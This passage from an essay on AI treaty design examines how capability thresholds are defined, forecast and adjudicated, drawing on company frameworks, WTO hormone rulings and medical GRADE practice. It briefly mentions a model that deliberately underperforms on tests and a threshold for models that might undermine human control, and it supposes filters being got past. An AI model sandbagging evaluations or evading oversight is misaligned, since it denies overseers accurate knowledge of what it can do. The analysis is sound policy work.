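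Zhang points out that companies could use the six attributes without agreeing on which attackers matter most. Their disagreements would at least be visible. At present, two companies can appear to measure the same risk when they have different attackers in mind.

### When a forecast can cross a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research raises a different problem, because a model doesn't have to exist for the company to cross it. One way to cross it is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its normal rate, if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

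Twice the rate of progress means two normal years' gains in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its computing power and uses it three times as efficiently, making its training nine times as effective. At twice that rate, its training would become 81 times as effective in a year (9 × 9), not 18 times. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would be a much easier threshold to reach, since Cotra estimates that researchers must work several times as fast before progress doubles.

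On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that it did not think its new Mythos 5.2 model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on its forecasts for later models and the general pace of its research, not on the performance of existing models. The two statements apply the same threshold to different constructs. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the first concerns one model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

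Forecasts are useful here because measurements arrive late. If a company releases a model every four months, and an evaluator needs three releases to distinguish a trend from luck, the company may have been working at the faster pace for a year before anyone can confirm it. Even then, the result may be too near the threshold to show whether it was crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

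But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, especially one they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts from METR's assessment of its research. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate because it was applying the threshold to itself, but a government accusing a rival's company might have a strong reason to.

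The word "expect" is also ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that progress will run at 1.5 times its normal rate and a 40% chance of three times. The average is 2.1 times, which is over the threshold, but the most likely outcome is under it. A treaty that counted forecasts would need to specify whether to use the average or the most likely outcome.

The same evidence would count differently under other companies' thresholds. Google DeepMind's equivalent applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has substantially sped up progress as a result, so a forecast alone could not meet it. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either an AI agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The doubling that METR estimated at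 Anthropic would fall well short of OpenAI's speed requirement.

How easily a threshold is crossed also depends on how much proof it requires. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had Critical cyber abilities. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that it believed Astra did have them. The company had become more confident that Astra met the threshold, which had not changed.

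Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability can't rule it out, but shouldn't say that the model has it. Google DeepMind uses the weaker standard for one of its thresholds, which concerns models that might evade human control. A model reaches that threshold if the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. A weak or inconclusive test therefore leaves the model over this threshold, but would leave it below a threshold that required proof of the ability.

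### What "capability" includes

The word "capability" leaves it unclear whether to count safeguards. Google DeepMind excludes them, defining its thresholds as levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". This makes sense when a company must add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. If safeguards could bring the model back below the threshold, the requirement would end, the company could remove them, and the model would cross the threshold again.

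Tools are another uncertainty. OpenAI's cyber threshold explicitly includes them, and OpenAI says Astra meets it "with the right tools and access". A poor score without tools is therefore weak evidence that a model is below that threshold. Google DeepMind tries to test models with suitable tools and enough computing power, so that the results also apply to systems people are likely to build with the model later. This requires testers to guess what people will build, and they may underestimate it.

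The hardest case is whether to count abilities that a model could gain through further training. Suppose a model succeeds at 10% of dangerous tasks when a company releases its weights, and at 40% after an attacker spends $100,000 on training it. In ordinary speech, we might say that the released model lacks the ability, just as a person who could learn to drive in ten lessons can't yet drive. A government worried about attackers would care more about the 40%. But it couldn't count every ability that training might add, because an attacker with unlimited money and data could make almost any model dangerous. A workable threshold would need a limit on further training, such as $1 million.

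The right limit depends on the threat. Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may work much harder to get dangerous help from a model than the company's own testers do, so its tests for misuse need to be cautious. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it is willing to use its own staff's progress as evidence for its research thresholds.

### Thresholds on the model or on the deployed system

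A treaty could apply its threshold to the model without safeguards or to the deployed system with them. A company can change its filters quickly without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of dangerous tasks without safeguards, and filters stop 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The deployed system's success rate is then 2%, below a treaty limit of 5%. If someone finds a trick that gets past the filters more often, so they stop only 70% of these attempts, the success rate rises to 12%, which is over the limit even though the model hasn't changed.

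A threshold on the model is also harder to evade, because a company can't get around it by showing inspectors a strict version of its product and loosening the filters later. But the company can still test the model badly, or the model may deliberately underperform. In that second case, OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

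The main argument for applying a threshold to the deployed system is that the system is closer to the harm than the model alone. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has an interest in rules that credit its safeguards, but the incentive he describes is real. If the treaty's 5% limit applied to the model in the example, the company would have to withhold the model however good its filters were, so it would gain nothing under the treaty by improving them.

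Google DeepMind's framework combines the approaches. Staff first judge whether a model without safeguards has reached a threshold. If it has, they judge whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough for release. Here they can consider how many people will have access and how often people have misused similar systems. A lack of misuse reports is therefore more clearly relevant to the second decision than to the first, though safeguards and poor detection can also keep reports rare.

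A treaty could use the same two steps, but it would have to say which failure counts as a violation. If crossing the threshold only obliges a country to require safeguards, a high score by a model without safeguards triggers that obligation but is not itself a violation. If the treaty bans models above the threshold, the same score could be enough to prove a violation.

A capability threshold can apply to the model alone or to the deployed system, including its safeguards. For open-weight models, the two kinds of threshold lead to nearly the same result, because few of the developer's safeguards last after release. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, a threshold on the deployed system is appropriate only as long as nobody steals the weights.

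## How an adjudicator would match each result to the treaty's threat

Even a treaty that settled all these choices would need an adjudicator (a panel, court or expert body) to decide whether a model crossed the threshold.

No treaty or court has a rule for sorting test results that seem to conflict. The procedure below combines ideas from measurement theory, medicine and trade law, and nobody has tried it on a dispute about AI.

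1. Turn the threshold into a threat specification, a statement of who could do what harm, with which system, resources and time, compared with what.
2. Describe every result in the same fields as the threat.
3. Take each pair of results that seems to conflict and decide which description fits it: they concern the same construct and can't both be true; they concern different constructs and are compatible; or they concern different constructs and conflict only if some bridging assumption is true. In the last case, write the assumption down.
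4. Test those assumptions, starting with the cheapest test.
5. Weigh only the results that still conflict.
6. If no result fits the threat, say so, then order a matched test or apply the treaty's default.

A panel that weighed the results before matching each one to the treaty's threat could easily favour the wrong evidence. An exam with thousands of questions gives a more precise figure than a trial with 200 people, but that precision does not help if the treaty is about what people can do in a laboratory.

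The fields are the parts of the probability expression introduced earlier, plus the comparator and the date. A government that objects that a field doesn't match the treaty's threat would have to predict how the result would change if it did.

### Cancer studies and treated cattle

The World Trade Organization (WTO) faced mismatched evidence in *EC–Hormones* (1998). The European Communities, the forerunner of today's EU, had banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires a government to base such a ban on a risk assessment.

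Several scientific reports that looked specifically at these hormones as growth promoters concluded that using five of the six was safe, and most added that this assumed good veterinary practice. The Europeans relied heavily on other work, including a set of 1987 cancer monographs, which examined whether the hormones, or whole categories of hormones, could cause cancer at all.

The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that this work showed "a general risk of cancer". But the agreement defines a risk assessment in terms of harm from substances in food, and none of the work had examined hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body therefore found the studies "relevant" but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand", and ruled against the ban.

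It also endorsed an earlier finding, which drew on expert advice, that the cancer monographs complemented the reassuring reports and did not contradict them. The reasoning is the same as in the mismatch argument, since a hormone may cause cancer at some dose while the traces left in a steak are harmless.

For the sixth hormone, MGA, the Europeans relied on a bridging assumption that may have been true but had no support. Nobody had given the panel a study of MGA. The Europeans argued that because MGA mimics progesterone, research on the group of hormones that includes progesterone should count. The Appellate Body replied that no study in evidence showed how closely MGA resembles those hormones, or what its residues do to people who eat them. A government has much the same problem if it cites an exam score as proof of what novices could do, with no evidence connecting the two.

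The Appellate Body said that a responsible government may act on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when lives are at stake. When the dispute returned in 2008, the Appellate Body held that a panel should check that the science comes from a respected source, that the conclusions follow from it, and that they justify the measure. The panel should not decide whether the government's risk assessment is correct.

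That approach wouldn't settle a dispute over a capability threshold. State A's scientists could reasonably conclude that a model had crossed it and State B's that it hadn't, and a panel that checked only for respectable reasoning would have to accept both conclusions. An AI treaty would therefore have to let the panel decide for itself whether the model had crossed the threshold, or say which government's judgement prevails when both are reasonable.

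### Lowering confidence by degrees

Medicine has a more gradual way to handle evidence that doesn't quite fit the question. Many writers of medical guidelines use the GRADE system to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect, from high to very low. They first define their question by its population, intervention, comparator and outcome. If the available studies differ from that question in ways likely to change the effect, the writers lower the rating by one level, or sometimes two. GRADE calls this mismatch indirectness (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, *Core GRADE 5*, 2025).

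The same study can be direct evidence for one question and indirect evidence for another. In a trial with more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to have a colonoscopy reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, although many of those invited never went. This result is direct evidence for a health minister planning a screening programme, but only indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to have a colonoscopy.

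Reviewers using GRADE also consider which way a mismatch shifts the result. Guyatt and colleagues describe trials that compared sunitinib with interferon-alfa for kidney cancer. Patients who got worse on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib or similar drugs, which should have narrowed the gap between the groups. Sunitinib still did better, and its lead would only have been larger without the switching, so there was no reason to be less confident that it was the better drug.

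The same reasoning works for AI. If novices gained 20 percentage points from a model with its safeguards on, the trial would also be good evidence about a threat in which the safeguards are off, because removing them is unlikely to make the model less helpful. If the novices gained nothing, the safeguards might be the reason, so the trial would be weak evidence that the model is harmless without them.

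Some GRADE practices would mislead an AI panel, though. Guideline writers seldom lower a rating because a study's patients differ from the population of interest, since most treatments have similar relative effects in different groups. But how much a model helps may depend heavily on whether the user is a novice or an expert. The GRADE practice of being cautious about substitute outcomes, such as bone density in place of fractures, is a better fit, and a panel should be at least as cautious about using an exam score in place of success in a laboratory.

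### An invented dispute

State A accuses State B of letting a company offer the public a model that the treaty requires it to withhold. The treaty's threshold concerns novices who have the model without safeguards, perhaps because someone has stolen it. Under the technical annex, a model crosses the threshold if it raises the share of novices who complete a certain laboratory procedure within 12 weeks by at least 15 percentage points, compared with internet search alone. The procedure uses a harmless virus.

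State A cites a benchmark and an agent test. State B cites an empty misuse record and a trial that found no clear benefit. All four pieces of evidence concern the same version of the model.

| | System | Person | Safeguards | Task | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty's threat | model in a chat window | novice, 12 weeks | off | laboratory procedure | internet search | threshold is 15 points |
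| State A's benchmark | bare model | none | off | written laboratory questions | experts | model 85%, experts 40% |
| State A's agent test | model with scaffold | none | off | planning the procedure on a computer | none | succeeded in 12 of 20 runs |
| State B's trial | model in a chat window | novice, 12 weeks | on | same laboratory procedure | internet search | 12% with the model, 10% without (100 people in each group) |
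| State B's misuse record | public product | anyone | on | any biological attack | none | no reports in six months |

State A's results measure different things from State B's two results, so they don't contradict one another. A model can plan the procedure in 60% of its runs while novices who use the guarded version gain only 2 percentage points.

The conflict comes from the two states' assumptions, at least one of which is wrong. State A assumes that novices would gain at least 15 points from a model this good at planning if its safeguards were off. State B assumes that the safeguards made no difference in its trial, so novices would have gained about 2 points without them too.

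State B's is easier to test, because the trial left a record of every conversation. The panel's experts read the conversations and find that the model refused or cut short 40% of the questions about the procedure. They then ask the model those questions with its safeguards off. It answers nearly all of them, and biologists who don't know which government supplied the evidence mark 85% of the answers correct. The safeguards were therefore blocking useful help, so the 2-point gain is probably too low for the threat in the treaty, though nobody knows by how much.

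State A's assumption now looks more plausible, because the model could give good answers to questions that real novices asked. But the novices might still have failed at the laboratory work, so the assumption remains unproven.

No result matches the threat, so the panel has nothing left to weigh. It should report that the evidence doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold. It should then order State B's trial repeated with the safeguards off, and apply whatever default the treaty provides until the results arrive.

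In the repeat trial, 45 of 150 novices (30%) succeed with the model and 15 of 150 (10%) succeed without it. The uplift is 20 points, with a 95% range from about 11 to 29. With no other evidence, the panel could estimate a roughly 87% chance that the true uplift is at least 15 points. That would be enough to decide that the model had crossed the threshold if the panel needed only to find this more likely than not, but not if it needed to be 95% sure. The treaty therefore has to set a standard of proof as well as a threshold.

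### The same evidence under a different threshold

Now suppose the annex had applied the same 15-point limit to the deployed system, with the public version's safeguards on. State B's original trial would then match the threat in every field of the table. It estimated a 2-point gain, with a 95% range from a 7-point loss to an 11-point gain. The whole range is below 15, so the panel should find the deployed system under the threshold. The repeat trial was larger, but it tested a version of the system that this threshold wouldn't cover.

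State A could object that the novices in State B's trial had no reason to try hard to get past the safeguards, whereas an attacker would. The Europeans similarly argued in *EC–Hormones* that the reassuring studies assumed farmers used the hormones properly, and that some might not. The first panel refused to count that risk. The Appellate Body held that this was a legal error, because the agreement covers risks "in human societies as they actually exist", including misuse and poor enforcement. But the Europeans still lost on this point, because they hadn't assessed how large the risk was. The most relevant study they submitted offered only a theoretical framework.

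State A would also need evidence that novices can get past these safeguards. It might recruit 20 novices, give each a question the model had refused, and find that 18 get a full answer within a day. The deployed system would then offer a persistent novice nearly as much help as the unguarded one, and the 20-point uplift from the repeat trial would become relevant again. The panel might have to reverse its finding, even though neither the model nor its filters had changed.

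The misuse record matches this threat better than the original one, but it is still weak evidence because so few people attempt biological attacks.

### Who should write the specification, and when

Switching one field of the specification from "off" to "on" changed the outcome, so governments would argue over every field. The procedure can't prevent these arguments, but it can make them happen before anyone knows which side each choice will help. If the panel wrote the specification after seeing the results, State A would insist on the unguarded model and State B on the deployed system, and both would have plausible arguments.

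Zhang wants testers to fix their assumptions about the attacker before they run a test, much as medical researchers and economists commit to an analysis plan before they see their data. A treaty could fix the whole definition of the threat in advance. Its members would decide which harms and attackers to cover and how much risk to accept, since these are political choices. A standing technical body would translate those decisions into tasks, time limits and comparators, and update these on a fixed schedule. Changes would apply only to models tested afterward, so that no government could rewrite the rules during a dispute.

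A company could also use a detailed specification to train its model to fail at the specified procedure while leaving it just as useful for similar ones. The technical body could reduce this problem by describing the threat publicly but keeping the exact procedure secret, and by choosing among several procedures for each test.

If the treaty contained only a vague phrase, the panel would have to write the specification itself, and it should send a draft to both governments before judging any results. Tribunals already consult the parties on drafts. In a dispute between the EU and the UK over a ban on fishing for sandeel, the tribunal issued an interim report on 27 March 2025, and each side asked it to review particular points. In its final ruling on 28 April, the tribunal rejected a claim that the ban lacked the best available scientific advice (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025).

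The panel's experts also need to be independent of the tests they judge. In the hormone dispute, a later panel consulted two scientists who had helped lead the international evaluations that Europe's new risk assessment criticised. In 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that this had denied Europe a fair process. By the same logic, someone who designed State A's benchmark shouldn't advise the panel on how good it is.

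Such experts could be hard to find. The panel in the hormone dispute identified only six available experts with extensive knowledge of risk analysis, and at least one government objected to each of them. There may be just as few experts on human uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues asked people who had run such trials to suggest others, and the people suggested were often already on the list. A treaty body could train and approve a group of experts before any dispute arises.

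### When an exact match is impossible

A panel that insists on a perfect match might never act, since no ethical test would let novices grow a dangerous virus.

In a related criticism of the WTO's rulings, *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues that strict demands for specific evidence, which arose in disputes about low risks, can't apply everywhere and would in some situations take away governments' right to choose their own level of protection.

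But the procedure doesn't require an exact match. A guide to using GRADE in global health, *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews*, notes that the people and treatments in a study rarely need to be identical to those in the question. Differences matter only if they are likely to change the result. A harmless virus is a good substitute for a dangerous one if it is as difficult to grow, but a poor substitute if it is much easier to grow. Guyatt and colleagues add that even very uncertain indirect evidence is better than none.

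A strict demand for matching evidence can favour action as well as inaction. In the invented dispute, it would exclude both State A's benchmark and State B's trial. With no evidence left, the outcome would depend on the treaty's default, and a default of restricting the model would favour action.

Deciding how much a difference matters still takes judgement. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* describes matching evidence to a decision as involving "many difficult value judgements". Two honest panels might disagree about whether undergraduates are a fair substitute for a lone attacker. Publishing the completed table, with a reason for each judgement, would at least show the governments where they disagree and which further test might settle it.

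### Models that change before the test ends

Recruiting novices and running a 12-week trial could easily take eight months, by which time the company may have released two newer models. With a fixed copy of the disputed version, the panel could still finish the trial, but it would learn nothing about the newer models.

Medicine has faced this problem too. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19. Then the virus changed, and in laboratory tests the drugs were much less effective at neutralising it. According to Guyatt and colleagues, a World Health Organization panel decided that the original trials were now only very indirect evidence. It strongly recommended against the drugs without waiting for new trials.

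An AI panel could use quick tests in the same way. It could put the questions from an old trial to the new model and have biologists mark the answers. If the old model answered 50% correctly and the new one 90%, a trial in which the old model didn't help novices would offer little reassurance about the new one. The quick test wouldn't measure how much the new model helps novices.

Because newer models are usually more capable, an adjudicator could also apply a finding that one model is above the threshold to its successors until the company shows that they lack the ability. A finding that a model is below the threshold would apply only to that version. This rule would sometimes restrict a safe model, such as a small, cheap successor, but the company could correct the mistake by having that model tested.

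### Who bears the burden when nothing fits

In *EC–Hormones*, the first panel required the Europeans to prove that their ban rested on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body held that this was a mistake for five of the six hormones, because the complaining governments, the United States and Canada, first had to make a case strong enough to succeed if unanswered. After reviewing the record, the Appellate Body decided that they had.

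Applied to AI, this rule would require State A to make the first case, which is hard when a company in another country holds the model, the test logs and the misuse records. In the hormone dispute, the United States and Canada declined to submit any assessment of MGA, saying that the material they knew of was confidential. The panel had almost no evidence on MGA, and the Europeans still lost on it. A company accused of crossing a threshold could benefit from secrecy in the same way.

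The treaty could divide the burden of proof between the two states. State A would have to give a credible reason for concern, and its benchmark and agent test would probably be enough. State B would then have to give the panel's experts access to the model and the relevant records, under rules that protect commercial secrets and dangerous information. If State B refused, the panel could assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable, so that a company couldn't strengthen its legal position by disclosing less.

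Even full access might not produce a result that matches the treaty's threat. In that case, the model stays available if State A has to prove that it is above the threshold, but faces restrictions, possibly for a long time, if State B has to prove that it is below. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Developers who have to prove that a model is safe may fail because the tests are inadequate, even when the model is harmless.

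The WTO's food safety agreement lets a government restrict a product provisionally when there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment. The government must base the restriction on the information available, look for better evidence, and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Disagreement among scientists isn't enough by itself to justify this, because a government can often assess a risk despite it.

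An AI treaty could likewise restrict a model temporarily while the panel runs a matched test. This seems fairer than a permanent presumption for either side, at least when a mistake could kill many people. But each government would have a reason to delay the test. State A might object to every expert to prolong the restriction, and State B might withhold access, hoping the restriction expires. The treaty could end the restriction on a fixed date if State A causes the delay, and extend it if State B does.

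The default should also take effect without a vote or an order from the panel. On 11 December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to decide appeals because the United States had blocked appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. If an AI treaty's restrictions depended on a panel and any government could block appointments to it, a government that expected to lose could prevent a restriction by keeping seats empty.
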